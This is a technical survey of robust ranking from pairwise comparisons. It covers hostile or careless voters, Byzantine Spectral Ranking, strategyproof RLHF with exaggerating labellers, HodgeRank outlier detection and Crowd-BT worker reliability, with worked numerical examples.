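Yang and Ma also allow a stronger adversary, who sees the results of the original votes, and perhaps the true scores, before choosing which pairs to add. The same bound holds, with λ_D computed from the enlarged data. But the adversary must choose all the extra comparisons at once, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who watches each new vote and stops collecting when a favourite is ahead. The paper is dated 6 October 2026, so other researchers have had no time to examine it, but it comes with a formalization in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

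In their simulations, the adversary added every missing pair among the bottom third of the items. Errors fell for both unweighted methods, and both did about as well as weighted maximum likelihood. This does not contradict the simulation in which Lee and colleagues found that weighting helped, because the new bound only limits how badly an unweighted method can do. Weighting may still do better when the comparisons are very lopsided.

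Yang and Ma also resampled votes on 30 models from LMArena, giving each model the same number of comparisons. One version added repeated comparisons within groups of three models, and the other added comparisons between random pairs from all 30. At 1,650 comparisons, λ_D was about 8 for the repeats and 95 for the random pairs, which makes the bound about 3.5 times smaller for the random pairs. The scores from random pairs were also closer to reference scores fitted to held-out votes. When a leaderboard can collect only a limited number of votes, choosing the matchups well can matter as much as collecting more.

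Extra honest comparisons can do harm if an adversary can falsify a fixed share of each item's pairs. Suppose 1,000 items are divided into two equal halves, and each item is compared with 20 others, about ten of them in the other half. An adversary limited to 2% of an item's pairs cannot falsify any, because 2% of 20 is less than one. If people then compare every pair within each half, each item has about 509 pairs, and the adversary can falsify ten of them, enough to falsify every pair between the halves. The guarantees for unweighted methods do not apply here, because they assume that every vote is honest.

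## Hostile and strategic voters

Hostile voters can corrupt every pair a little, so guarantees against them assume a limit on the share of hostile voters rather than the share of corrupted pairs. How much damage a given share of voters can do depends on how freely they may vote.

### Voters who follow the model in reverse

The hostile voters that Suh and colleagues study have little freedom, because they always follow the mirror image of the Bradley–Terry model. If a share η of the voters is honest and p is the honest chance that i beats j, the mixed win rate is

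(1 − η) + (2η − 1) · p

An analyst who knows η can recover p by subtracting 1 − η and dividing by 2η − 1.

Dividing by 2η − 1 also magnifies the chance errors in the observed win rate. These errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so the analyst needs 1/(2η − 1)² times as many votes to get the same accuracy. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of voters are hostile, 4 times at 25%, 25 times at 40% and 2,500 times at 49%.

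Suh and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this cost. On an Erdős–Rényi comparison graph, the total number of votes needed to find the top K of n items is, up to a constant,

n log n / ((2η − 1)² Δ²), where Δ = (w_K − w_(K+1)) / w_max

Here Δ is the gap between the K-th and (K+1)-th weights as a share of the largest weight. This is a minimax result. Their method succeeds with this many votes whatever the weights, and with far fewer votes every method fails on some set of weights with the same gap. To prove the lower bound, they replace one item in the top K with an item from outside it. This changes the win rates on at most about 2n pairs, and each vote on those pairs carries information of order (2η − 1)²Δ², so with too few votes no method can reliably tell the two rankings apart.

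The method corrects the win rates and runs Rank Centrality on half of the compared pairs. It then uses the other half to refit each item's weight with the others held fixed, and accepts a new value only if it differs from the old one by more than a threshold, which shrinks over about log n rounds. The refitting is necessary because Rank Centrality guarantees only a small average error.

In simulations with 1,000 items and a known η close to one half, the number of votes needed to find the top ten in 99% of trials followed the 1/(2η − 1)² curve almost exactly. Careless voters, who choose at random, do much less harm than reverse voters. Their multiplier is 1/η², so if 40% of voters are careless, they multiply the number of votes needed by 2.8, compared with 25 for the same share of reverse voters.

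### When the hostile share is unknown

An analyst rarely knows η. Suppose the favourite wins 68% of the votes on each of two unrelated pairs. All voters could be honest, with each favourite having a true 68% chance of winning a vote. The same result would also occur if 80% of voters were honest, the rest reversed their votes, and the true chance were 80%, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The two cases differ in the correlation between one voter's answers. If everyone is honest, a voter picks both favourites or both underdogs 56% of the time. If a fifth of the voters are hostile, this rises to 68%, because a hostile voter who picks one underdog will probably pick the other.

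Suh and colleagues use tensor decomposition to exploit such patterns. They tabulate how often answers to pairs and triples of questions occur together, and split the tables into one part for each population. They estimate η from the relative sizes of the parts, then use that estimate in the method for a known share. This works only if each voter answers several questions, because answers from unrelated people show no such pattern.

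The method is guaranteed to find the top K with about n log² n / ((2η − 1)⁴Δ⁴) votes. For η = 0.75 and Δ = 0.1, the factor that multiplies n log n rises from 400 to 160,000, and there is an extra factor of log n. Small errors in η have a large effect when the two populations are nearly equal. Estimating 0.56 when the truth is 0.55 changes the divisor 2η − 1 from 0.10 to 0.12. Suh and colleagues conjecture that every method that first estimates η and then ranks the items needs the extra votes, but they leave open whether a different kind of method could avoid them.

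They did not run this version because it needs too much storage. In their simulation with 1,000 items, a full table of three-way patterns would have about 70 trillion entries. Simply counting each item's wins may be enough. Nihar Shah and Martin Wainwright had shown that this method finds the top K with close to the minimum number of votes under a broad class of models. Reverse voters do not change the order of expected win counts if all items have similar opponents, so counting does not require η. However, Shah and Wainwright assume a different way of spreading votes over pairs, so their theorem does not carry over directly.

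### Rank Centrality and reverse voting

Datar and colleagues place no limits on what hostile voters can do, and first examine how well Rank Centrality performs against them. Rank Centrality scores items by the stationary distribution of a random walk, which is the share of time the walk spends at each item in the long run.

Suppose A, B and C have weights 6, 2 and 1, and voters compare only A with B and B with C. B wins a quarter of its votes against A. Dividing this share by 2, the largest number of opponents any item has, gives the probability 1/8 that the walk at A moves to B. The walk at B moves to A with probability 3/8. In the long run, equally many moves go each way, so the walk spends three times as long at A as at B. Likewise, it spends twice as long at B as at C, which recovers the weights 6:2:1. This works for any Bradley–Terry weights because, when the time spent at each item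 is proportional to its weight, moves from i to j and from j to i both occur at a rate proportional to w_i · w_j/(w_i + w_j).

Sahand Negahban, Sewoong Oh and Devavrat Shah proved that when votes are honest, the relative error is at most of order √(log n/(knp)), where k is the number of votes per pair and np is the average number of opponents. The error therefore tends to zero as people cast more votes.

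Suppose a share f of the voters always picks the weaker item. They need to know the order of the items, but not the comparison graph or anybody else's votes. A favourite with a true chance p of winning a vote gets only (1 − f)p of the votes. With f = 20%, a 3:1 favourite looks like a 1.5:1 favourite. A favourite loses its majority once f exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 9% for a 55% favourite. The milder reverse voters of Suh and colleagues cannot take away a favourite's majority while they are a minority.

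Datar and colleagues prove that, for some true weights, the relative error of Rank Centrality stays above a constant times the hostile share, however many items and votes there are. The constant is at most 0.004, but the harm in practice can be far greater. In their simulation with 200 items, a 30% share of reverse voters brought Kendall's τ close to 0, so the ranking was essentially random. At that share, every favourite with a true chance of winning below 71% loses its majority. The simulation drew weights evenly between 1 and 100, so about 60% of pairs were that close.

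### Removing voters with improbable answers

A single vote cannot show that a voter is dishonest, because an honest voter might also have picked the weaker item. In Byzantine Spectral Ranking, Datar and colleagues therefore have each selected voter compare one item with many others, and they examine that voter's answers together.

Suppose an item has 20 opponents and honest voters prefer it in 12 of the 20 comparisons, give or take two. A voter who prefers it all 20 times stands out. Hostile voters could hide by voting for the item against ten chosen opponents and against it in the other ten comparisons, for an unremarkable total of ten wins. But if the analyst subtracts the wins over the second ten opponents from the wins over the first ten, each of these voters scores 10 and a typical honest voter scores about 0.

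The analyst does not know which split of the opponents into two groups will expose the hostile voters, so the algorithm tries every split. For each one it computes every voter's score, takes the median, and flags the voters whose scores are far from it. The median is reliable as long as most voters are honest. If the number of flagged voters exceeds a limit, the algorithm removes them all. Otherwise it keeps them, because so few cannot shift the result much. Rank Centrality then runs on the remaining votes. The filter can leave in hostile voters who do little harm, which Datar and colleagues regard as an advantage because these voters' votes on other pairs may be useful.

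With 20 opponents there are about a million splits, and with 30 there are about a billion. A faster version divides the opponents into groups of about log₂ n and checks each group separately. With 1,000 items, each group has ten opponents and 1,024 splits, and the total running time grows as n².

The guarantee for the fast version holds when the hostile share is at most (1 − ε)/2, each item has about 10C² log n opponents, and each pair gets at least 18(2 + C/8) log n/ε² votes. C is a constant that the analyst chooses, and a larger C makes failure less likely. With high probability, the relative error is then at most

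480 · b^(5/2) · max(log n / k, √(log log n / log n))

where b is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. Extra votes per pair reduce only the first term. The second depends on the number of items alone, and it falls very slowly, from 0.53 for a thousand items to 0.44 for a million. Even with b = 1, the bound does not drop below 100% until n has more than a million digits, so it proves only that the error eventually vanishes.

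The number of votes required is also large. With C = 8, the smallest value the underlying Rank Centrality theorem allows, ranking 10,000 items with 40% hostile voters requires about 12,400 votes on each pair. When all voters are honest, a constant number per pair is enough. Datar and colleagues leave open whether fewer than order log n votes per pair could be enough against hostile voters.

The prescribed threshold for flagging voters is so high that, by the paper's calculation, it cannot flag anybody until there are about 10²¹ items. The experiments therefore used lower thresholds set by hand. They covered four hostile strategies at various shares of hostile voters, with 200 items and 100 votes per pair. The filter was weakest against voters who all followed one random order of the items, a strategy that requires no knowledge of the true weights. Even then, the filter's error was about half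 that of plain Rank Centrality. As the numbers of items and votes per pair increased together, the filter's error fell slowly, while that of plain Rank Centrality stayed level.

They also used 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and replaced some of the people with simulated hostile voters. The filter did better than plain Rank Centrality for most strategies and shares of hostile voters, even though the test favored plain Rank Centrality by taking its scores on the original data as the truth. The experiments are good evidence for filtering voters by their answer patterns, but the theorem does not cover the thresholds that made the filter work.

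### Why half is the limit

No method can recover the weights once half of the voters are hostile. If the honest half votes according to weights w and the hostile half according to very different weights w′, the votes look exactly the same as they would if the two halves swapped roles. Every method therefore gives the same answers with the same probabilities in both cases, so it cannot be accurate in both.

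Suppose a method were right more than half the time in each world. Then its answer would be close to w with probability above one half, and likewise for w′. Those probabilities add up to more than 1, so some answers would have to be close to both, which is impossible because w and w′ are far apart. If more than half of the voters are hostile, the extra ones can vote honestly and the same argument applies.

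The hostile half in this argument votes as sincere people with other tastes would, so the analyst cannot tell from the votes which half to trust. The limit is higher than the one-quarter limit for corrupted pairs because the analyst assigns voters to pairs at random, and hostile voters cannot concentrate on the few pairs that decide how two groups of items compare.

### Labellers who exaggerate

Someone who labels answers for a language model is more likely to want the model to share their taste than to want only to ruin the ranking, as a Byzantine voter might. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Each of k labellers has their own reward function, a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across labellers. A labeller may vote as if their weights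 were different. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a policy they like better by doing so, however the others vote.

Suppose labeller 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeller 2 only about the second, each with weight 1. Answer a has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer b has (0.75, 0). If both labellers are honest, the total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the policy gives a. But if labeller 1 falsely reports a weight of −1 on the second feature, the total for a appears to be only 0.5 and the policy switches to b. Labeller 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeller 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

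One labeller can do far more damage than this. Suppose 100 labellers care about accuracy with weight 0.01 each, and one other labeller cares about something else with weight 1. Answer a is accurate, while answer b is inaccurate but has a trace of what the other labeller likes and a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. The other labeller claims to care only about the third feature, with weight 1. This makes b look slightly better in total than a, so the policy chooses b, which is worthless to the 100 labellers and worth almost nothing to the one who lied.

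Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this worst case for Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that fits a reward function to each labeller and maximizes a cautious estimate of their sum. They also show that labellers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeller, but they do not prove the same worst case for it.

The extreme example works only because the liar claims a preference 100 times as strong as anybody else's. Rescaling every labeller's weights to the same overall size would prevent this, but the lie in the two-person example would still work, because b would still appear to be worth 0.53 and a only 0.5.

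### What strategyproofness costs

Strategyproof methods exist, but they can perform badly. With only one prompt, choosing an answer from the labellers' preferences is an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three options can win, the only strategyproof way to choose a winner without using chance is to let one fixed voter decide.

Suppose five labellers judge two of the possible answers, and one of them, the dictator, alone decides which is chosen. The dictator values the first answer at 1 and the second at 0.99, while the other four value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The dictator picks the first, which has a total value of 1, although the second has a total of 4.99. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, even if it uses randomness and has unlimited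 labels.

They get around this with an extra assumption, that a policy can raise or lower each feature of its answers without affecting the others. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeller's votes by maximum likelihood.
2. Put a confidence region around each labeller's weights.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
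4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five labellers give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. If the last one claims 500, the median is still 3, but the average rises from 3 to 102. Under the extra assumption, only the sign of the median matters, because the best policy raises every feature with a positive median as far as it can and lowers every feature with a negative one. Someone who likes a feature can change that sign only by pretending to dislike it, which works against them.

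The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median close to zero. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks at the rate √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of votes per labeller. The bound is worse when the labeller's examples provide little information about some of the answers a policy could give.

The developer also gives up some quality. Leaving out logarithms and the effect of coverage, the shortfall from the best average reward is at most of order

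√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the second from estimation error. If the number of labellers doubles, each one must cast four times as many votes to keep the second term constant, so the total number of votes rises eightfold.

The first term is also too optimistic when tastes are lopsided. Its proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of labellers grows. Suppose 60% of labellers mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% like it a lot, with a weight of 1. The average is +0.34 and the median is −0.1, and adding labellers does not close the gap. The policy will suppress a feature that it should promote.

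The extra assumption is doubtful for language models too. For example, a policy cannot set an answer's length and level of detail independently, because more detail usually makes the answer longer. The developer must also know who cast each vote, as in Byzantine Spectral Ranking.

### When ordinary RLHF becomes a fair vote

Developers usually pool all the votes and fit one model without recording who cast them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on average, this model serves every labeller exactly as well as a lottery that picks a labeller at random for each question and gives the answer that person would choose. The result assumes that preferences are linear in known features and that people ask the finished model the same mix of questions as in training. It holds because maximum likelihood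 makes the model's choices match the labellers' choices, feature by feature, just as it makes expected wins match observed wins when fitting Bradley–Terry scores.

If labellers always choose the answer they prefer, pooled RLHF becomes a vote on each question, where each answer's probability equals its share of the votes. This is strategyproof, because a labeller who votes for the answer they like less can only make that answer more likely.

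Real labellers are less consistent, which makes manipulation possible. Someone who mildly prefers an answer might choose it 70% of the time. By choosing it every time, they raise its share of the votes and move the model towards their taste. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeller can always gain by exaggerating a little more, so no report is optimal. Such exaggeration is hardly lying, since the labeller still votes for the answer they prefer.

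They also bound the distance between pooled RLHF and the strategyproof vote. If every labeller chooses their favourite at least 95% of the time on every question, the distance is at most about 5% of the average size of the feature differences. But the bound depends on the question where each labeller is closest to indifferent, so one labeller who is nearly indifferent on a single question makes it almost useless. The result applies to a model that gives each answer about as often as the fitted probabilities predict, not to a policy trained further towards always giving the highest-scoring answer.

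A strategyproof vote of this kind ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer answer a, by 0.1 each, and 10 people strongly prefer b, by 1 each. Answer b is better overall, by 10 to 9, but the lottery picks a 90% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such lotteries is unbounded in the worst case but small when people's preferences are similar.

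They calculated the welfare loss for real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers (2,387 annotators). The lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in all four, and the loss was smaller where majorities were larger. On the language model data, the lottery left some people worse off than random answers, but so did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare. The calculation treats the preferences fitted to people's choices as sincere, so it measures the welfare lost to strategyproofness and gives no evidence on how often labellers exaggerate.

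## Finding outlying votes in image and video quality ratings

Engineers who design compression software need to know how much of the resulting damage to a picture people notice. They can ask viewers to rate each version from 1 to 5, but people use the scale differently, and a careless rating is hard to tell from a careful one. Many researchers therefore show two versions and ask which looks better. These comparisons can contradict one another, and analysts can use the contradictions to look for unreliable votes. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Statistical Ranking* that online raters work without supervision. Some answer carelessly or dishonestly, and others click at random when they tire during a long session.

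Two collections of votes recur in this work. In the video collection, 209 people cast 38,400 votes on 10 clips, each shown in its original form and 15 damaged versions. Every pair of versions of the same clip received 32 votes. In the image collection, 186 people cast 23,097 votes over the internet on 15 pictures, again with 15 damaged versions each, but some pairs received far more votes than others. The 16 versions of each clip or picture are ranked separately.

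An older test for careless raters counts how often a rater's answers form a cycle, across every set of three items. It works only when the rater has compared every pair, and it is weak even then. Clicking at random produces a cycle in only one out of four sets, and always picking the worse version never produces one.

### Ranking by least squares

HodgeRank measures contradictions across the whole dataset, even if many comparisons are missing. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed it as an alternative to ranking methods that take too long to compute. It records a vote between i and j as Y = +1 if i won and −1 if j won, and chooses the scores that minimize

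Σ (θ_i − θ_j − Y)²

Each vote thus counts as a noisy measurement of a score gap. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to winning 75% of votes, because 75 wins at +1 and 25 losses at −1 average +0.5. These scores are not the log-odds of the Bradley–Terry model.

If every pair has the same number of votes, an item's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of votes per pair times the number of items. In one of the video rankings, the best version won 443 of its 480 votes, so its score is 406/(32 × 16) = 0.79. This score is a form of the Borda count, which least squares extends to incomplete data.

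The fitted gaps are the part of the data consistent with a single ranking. The rest is cyclic, running around loops of items without raising or lowering any item overall. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of this cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also split it into cycles among three items and longer loops that do not break down into such triangles. If nearly all the inconsistency is in triangles, the broad order is sound and only the order of close neighbours is doubtful. For example, people may disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

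Honest votes can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank three items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

### Locating a false vote

Suppose there is a true order and each pair has one vote, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. At least one vote must be false, but reversing any one of the three gives a consistent order. HodgeRank gives all three items a score of 0 and misses every vote by 1, so we can't tell from these votes which one is false.

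With a fourth item, D, which lost to A and beat C, the vote for C over A is part of two cycles, one through B and one through D. Reversing that vote removes both cycles, while any other explanation needs at least two false votes. Least squares gives A a score of 0.25, B and D scores of 0, and C a score of −0.25. The fitted score differences are off by 1.5 for the vote for C over A and by 0.75 for each of the other four votes.

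D helps because it falls between A and C. If it had lost to all three, it would have created no new cycle, and we still couldn't locate the false vote. The cycle filter for Bradley–Terry data also uses cycles as evidence, but it deletes whole pairs instead of examining single votes as the method of Xu and colleagues does.

### An error term for every vote

Xu and colleagues give each vote its own error term E:

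Y = (θ_i − θ_j) + E + noise

They assume that E is zero for most votes and large for a few, the outliers. With as many error terms as votes, the model could explain any data perfectly, so the fit charges a price λ for each unit of error:

minimize ½ Σ (Y − (θ_i − θ_j) − E)² + λ Σ |E|

Statisticians call this an L1 penalty, and a fit that uses one a LASSO. The penalty sets most of the error terms to exactly zero. Some methods for training reward models on mislabelled votes use similar terms.

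The same fit is a regression with a loss function that Huber proposed for data with outliers. For fixed scores that miss a vote by r, the best E for that vote minimizes ½(r − E)² + λ|E|, and the minimum value is Huber's loss at r.

- If |r| is at most λ, the best E is 0 and the cost is r²/2.
- If |r| is larger than λ, the best E absorbs everything beyond λ, and the cost is λ|r| − λ²/2.

Together, these two costs form Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. It limits each vote's influence on the scores to λ, whereas in ordinary least squares that influence grows in proportion to the vote's residual.

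With the five votes above, a penalty of 1.5 or more leaves every E at zero. At any lower penalty, only the vote for C over A has a nonzero E, so the method identifies the false vote. With the triangle alone, all three votes are equally suspect.

The error terms E depend only on the cyclic part of the data, because the scores can fit everything else. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate E from the cyclic part, then subtract it from the votes and find the scores by ordinary least squares.

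### When the method provably finds the outliers

Xu and colleagues prove that the fit flags exactly the false votes, with high probability, under three conditions:

- **No ranking can absorb the errors.** If every vote on one item is wrong by the same amount, the item's score simply moves and no contradiction appears.
- **Honest votes look different from false ones.** The proof measures the difference by a number η, which must be above 0 and is at most 1. In the triangle it is 0, because all three votes contradict one another equally. Adding D raises it to 1/2.
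- **The errors are large.** They must stand out from the noise in the honest votes.

If the second condition fails, the fit is more likely than not to flag at least one honest vote, and if the third fails, it is more likely than not to either miss an outlying vote or flag an honest one. Random comparison graphs with many votes per item easily meet the second condition, because each vote has only a small effect on the scores.

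The third condition is a serious obstacle. The price λ must be high enough that chance alone would not push any of the m votes past it. When each item has many votes, the theorem's requirement is approximately

λ ≥ 2σ √(log m) / η

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a video ranking with 3,840 votes, this is at least 5.7σ. Votes that record only a winner are very noisy. If the favourite wins 80% of the time, σ is 0.8 and λ has to be at least 4.6. But the fit misses an upset by 1 plus the fitted gap, which is at most about 2.5 in this ranking, so no vote would be flagged. Collecting more votes does not help, because each error term still has only one vote to estimate it from.

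The theorem is more useful when people or instruments report the size of a difference. For yes-or-no votes, Xu and colleagues suggest setting λ to 1 or flagging a fixed share of votes, such as the most suspicious 5%. Setting λ to 1 flags every vote that contradicts the fitted order, including honest ones.

### Less bias and less computation

The L1 penalty also shrinks the estimated errors. With the five votes, the error term of the false vote is 3 − 2λ and A's score is 1 − λ/2. At λ = 1, the error is 1 and A's score is 0.5. Without the false vote, the other four fit perfectly with A at 1, B and D at 0 and C at −1, so the false vote's error is 3. The penalized fit identifies the false vote but still lets it pull the scores of A and C together. The simplest remedy is to drop the flagged votes and refit.

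Xu and colleagues also use linearized Bregman iteration, which approximates a continuous process called inverse scale space. The process keeps a running total of each vote's miss, and when a total reaches 1, that vote gets an error term of full size. In the example, the false vote's total grows at a rate of 1.5 and the honest votes' totals at 0.75, so the false vote's total reaches 1 at time 0.67. Its error term then jumps to 3, every miss falls to zero, and the honest votes' totals stop at 0.5. With real, noisy votes the totals keep growing, so the analyst has to stop the process before it flags honest votes. The stopping time plays the same role as 1/λ.

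Each step takes little computation, so the method can handle much larger data. Xu and colleagues tested it on an image with 29,322 pixels, using 346,737 measured differences in brightness between nearby pixels. They added noise to every measurement, and added errors ten times the size of the noise to 10% of them. The standard LASSO programs could not solve the problem. The new method reconstructed the image with an error of 0.17%, compared with 1.66% for least squares.

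*Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2017) replaces the LASSO's penalty on outliers with a limit K on their number. Its trimming method fits the scores, drops the K votes that fit worst, refits the scores to the rest, and repeats until the set of dropped votes stops changing. The method always stops, though perhaps at a local optimum. On simulated votes, it was about 30 to 90 times as fast as the LASSO.

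A closely related version corrects the K votes instead of dropping them. Its guarantee covers few outliers. In the paper's example, with ten items and one vote per pair, the guarantee holds for one false vote among 45 but not two. By the same calculation for a video ranking, it holds for at most 74 false votes among 3,840, or about 2%.

An adaptive version sets K, the number of votes to drop, automatically. It first drops three quarters of the votes that contradict the fitted order, starting with the worst, and then raises K by 3% per round. It stops when K reaches the number of votes that contradict the order.

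### Simulated votes and real ratings

In the 2014 simulations, 16 items had a random true order and every honest vote followed it. Xu and colleagues then reversed a random share of the votes and measured how often a randomly chosen reversed vote looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 100% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing.

| Votes | 5% reversed | 25% reversed | 40% reversed | 45% reversed | 50% reversed |
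|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 90.3% | 78.2% | 50.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 93.3% | 50.1% |

These are the LASSO results, and linearized Bregman iteration did about as well. The task was easier than cleaning real votes, because no honest voter preferred the worse item. Suppose instead that the better item wins 75% of honest votes and that 10% of votes are reversed. Out of 100 votes, the worse item then wins about 30, of which 22 or 23 are honest. Flagging all 30 would remove mostly honest votes, and the outcome of a vote doesn't show whether it is honest.

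The same difficulty appears in the video ratings. For one clip, the adaptive method flagged 716 of 3,840 votes, or 19%. Exactly 716 votes contradict its final order, so it removed every disagreement. For one picture, it flagged 173 of about 1,650 votes, or 10%. Nobody knows how many of the flagged votes were mistakes.

Removing so many votes changed the order of only a few close neighbours, but it distorted the gaps between scores. The gap between the second and third videos grew from 0.05 to 0.12, and the gap between the eighth and ninth shrank from 0.34 to 0.21. If all votes agree with the order, the scores mostly reflect rank, and a Bradley–Terry fit has no finite scores.

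Flagging only the most suspicious 5% of votes is gentler, and Xu and colleagues found some evidence that it improves rankings. In the image collection, least squares ranked a version with blocky patches in the background just above a blurred one, and 7 of the 11 people who compared them directly agreed. After the method removed outliers, many of them from other pairs, the blurred version moved ahead. When 20 more people judged the two carefully in a laboratory, 80% preferred the blurred version. These new votes were not used in the fit, so they provide an independent test, but only for one pair.

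Sports results show most clearly that an outlier need not be an error. Xu and colleagues applied the method to the score margins of 1,230 basketball games, and the 13 games flagged as most suspicious included four heavy losses by the Atlanta Hawks. Removing the 13 games moved the Hawks up from 18th to 15th, although they really had lost by those margins. Among 4,074 tennis matches, the method flagged Nikolay Davydenko's win over Rafael Nadal, along with other results.

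In the 2017 paper, Xu and colleagues suggest that analysts could also count how many of each rater's votes the method flags and remove all the votes of unreliable raters. Like Byzantine Spectral Ranking, this requires a record of who cast each vote.

### Attackers who stay consistent

Coordinated false votes can be consistent with one another, as in the five-item example of Agarwal and colleagues, and error terms cannot detect such votes. Suppose A beat B and D, B and D each beat C, and someone reverses A's two wins. Least squares still fits every vote perfectly, so the error terms remain at zero. If false votes outnumber honest ones on a pair, the method may well flag the honest ones.

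Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, study an adversary who wants a chosen item to rank first under HodgeRank or Rank Centrality. They prove that an adversary who sees and controls all the data can make HodgeRank return the adversary's target scores. The chosen item ranked first in their simulations and tests on real data, and they report that the attack can also work with partial knowledge of the votes or the results.

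The assumptions favor the adversary, who may add, delete or reverse any number of votes without penalty and need not avoid detection. The attack looks for a small change to the data, but the theorem does not limit the size of that change. The theorem shows that HodgeRank has no built-in protection, but leaves open whether a detector would notice the false votes. Ma and colleagues leave attacks with a limited budget to future work.

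The same group later criticized this kind of model because nobody can change the result of a finished match or a ballot that has been cast. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* by Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), the adversary can only add fake votes during collection, without knowing which votes will come later. They report that this weaker adversary can still manipulate both ranking methods in simulations and on real data. Their new model is closer to vote rigging on a public leaderboard, where an attacker can add votes but cannot change other people's.

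One possible response is to train a detector on examples of manipulation. *Detection of decision-making manipulation in the pairwise comparisons method* (2024) tests neural networks on tables of comparisons altered by three attack algorithms, and concludes that detection remains difficult, especially for more complex manipulation. A network trained on known attacks may also miss a new one. Limits on who can vote, and on which pairs, do not require recognizing the attack afterwards.

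## Crowd workers who guess, reverse their answers or favour one side

A worker's full voting history is better evidence of carelessness or dishonesty than any single vote. Someone who picks the weaker item in half of 60 easy comparisons is probably guessing, and someone who picks it nearly every time is probably reversing the answers. Crowdsourcing sites usually record who cast each vote because they pay by the task, so analysts can estimate how reliable each worker is while ranking the items.

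### A reliability for each worker

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, add one number per worker to the Bradley–Terry model and call the result Crowd-BT. Worker k reports the model's outcome with probability η_k and its reverse otherwise. If p_ij is the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j, then

P(worker k picks i over j) = η_k · p_ij + (1 − η_k) · (1 − p_ij)

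This is the mixture that Suh and colleagues use, but with a separate η for each worker instead of one share for the whole crowd. A worker with η near 1 is reliable, one with η near 1/2 is a spammer, and one with η near 0 nearly always reverses the answer. Chen and colleagues call the last kind "malicious or poorly informed", because someone who misread the question and picked the easier text instead of the harder one would vote the same way. Someone with sincerely opposite tastes would too. The discussion of minority views takes up this difficulty.

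The log-likelihood adds up the logarithm of this probability over all votes:

L(η, θ) = Σ_k Σ log[η_k · p_ij + (1 − η_k) · (1 − p_ij)]

The inner sum runs over the votes in which worker k picked i over j. Chen and colleagues also add votes of adjustable weight against a phantom player to keep the scores finite.

A vote for i over j now pushes their score gap by

(2η_k − 1) · p_ij(1 − p_ij) / P(worker k picks i over j)

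A vote from a perfect worker pushes the score gap by 1 − p_ij, as in the ordinary model. A spammer's vote has no effect, and a vote from a worker who always reverses their answers (η = 0) pushes the gap the other way, so it counts for the other item. The formula also limits the effect of rare mistakes. In the ordinary model, a vote for an item with a 1% chance of winning pushes the gap by 0.99. If the voter has η = 0.9, the push is only 0.07, because the vote is more likely to be a mistake than a real upset.

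Chen and colleagues fit the model by adjusting the scores with the reliabilities held fixed, then adjusting each worker's reliability with the scores held fixed, and repeating. The likelihood can have several peaks, so the result depends on the starting point. They suggest starting with η = 1 for every worker, which makes the first step an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

### Three workers

Suppose A, B and C have weights 9, 3 and 1. Three workers vote 100 times on each pair, and the results match the expected numbers exactly.

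| Worker | True η | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75 | 75 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 55 | 55 | 58 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Total of 300 | | 155 | 155 | 158 |

The ordinary model puts A 10 Elo points above B, although the true gap is 191 points. Given these scores, the best reliabilities are 1 for workers 1 and 2 and 0 for worker 3. The next fit therefore counts worker 3's votes in reverse, which widens the gap to 124 points. The second round lowers worker 2's reliability to about 0.64 and widens the gap to 189 points. Further rounds approach the true values.

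The fit succeeds because the pooled votes slightly favour the right order. If worker 2 guessed every time, the votes on each pair would split 150–150 and the first fit would give all three items the same score. The model would then predict a 50% result for every worker, whatever their reliability, and neither step could change the estimates. If worker 2 had η = 0.4, the pooled votes would favour C, and the fit would end with the ranking reversed and worker 3 rated as perfect.

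### An upside-down ranking that fits equally well

That wrong answer would fit the votes exactly as well as the right one. Changing the sign of every score turns each p_ij into 1 − p_ij. If every η_k also becomes 1 − η_k, the two terms in the worker's probability swap places and their sum stays the same. The phantom player does not separate the two answers, because it gives every item one win and one loss.

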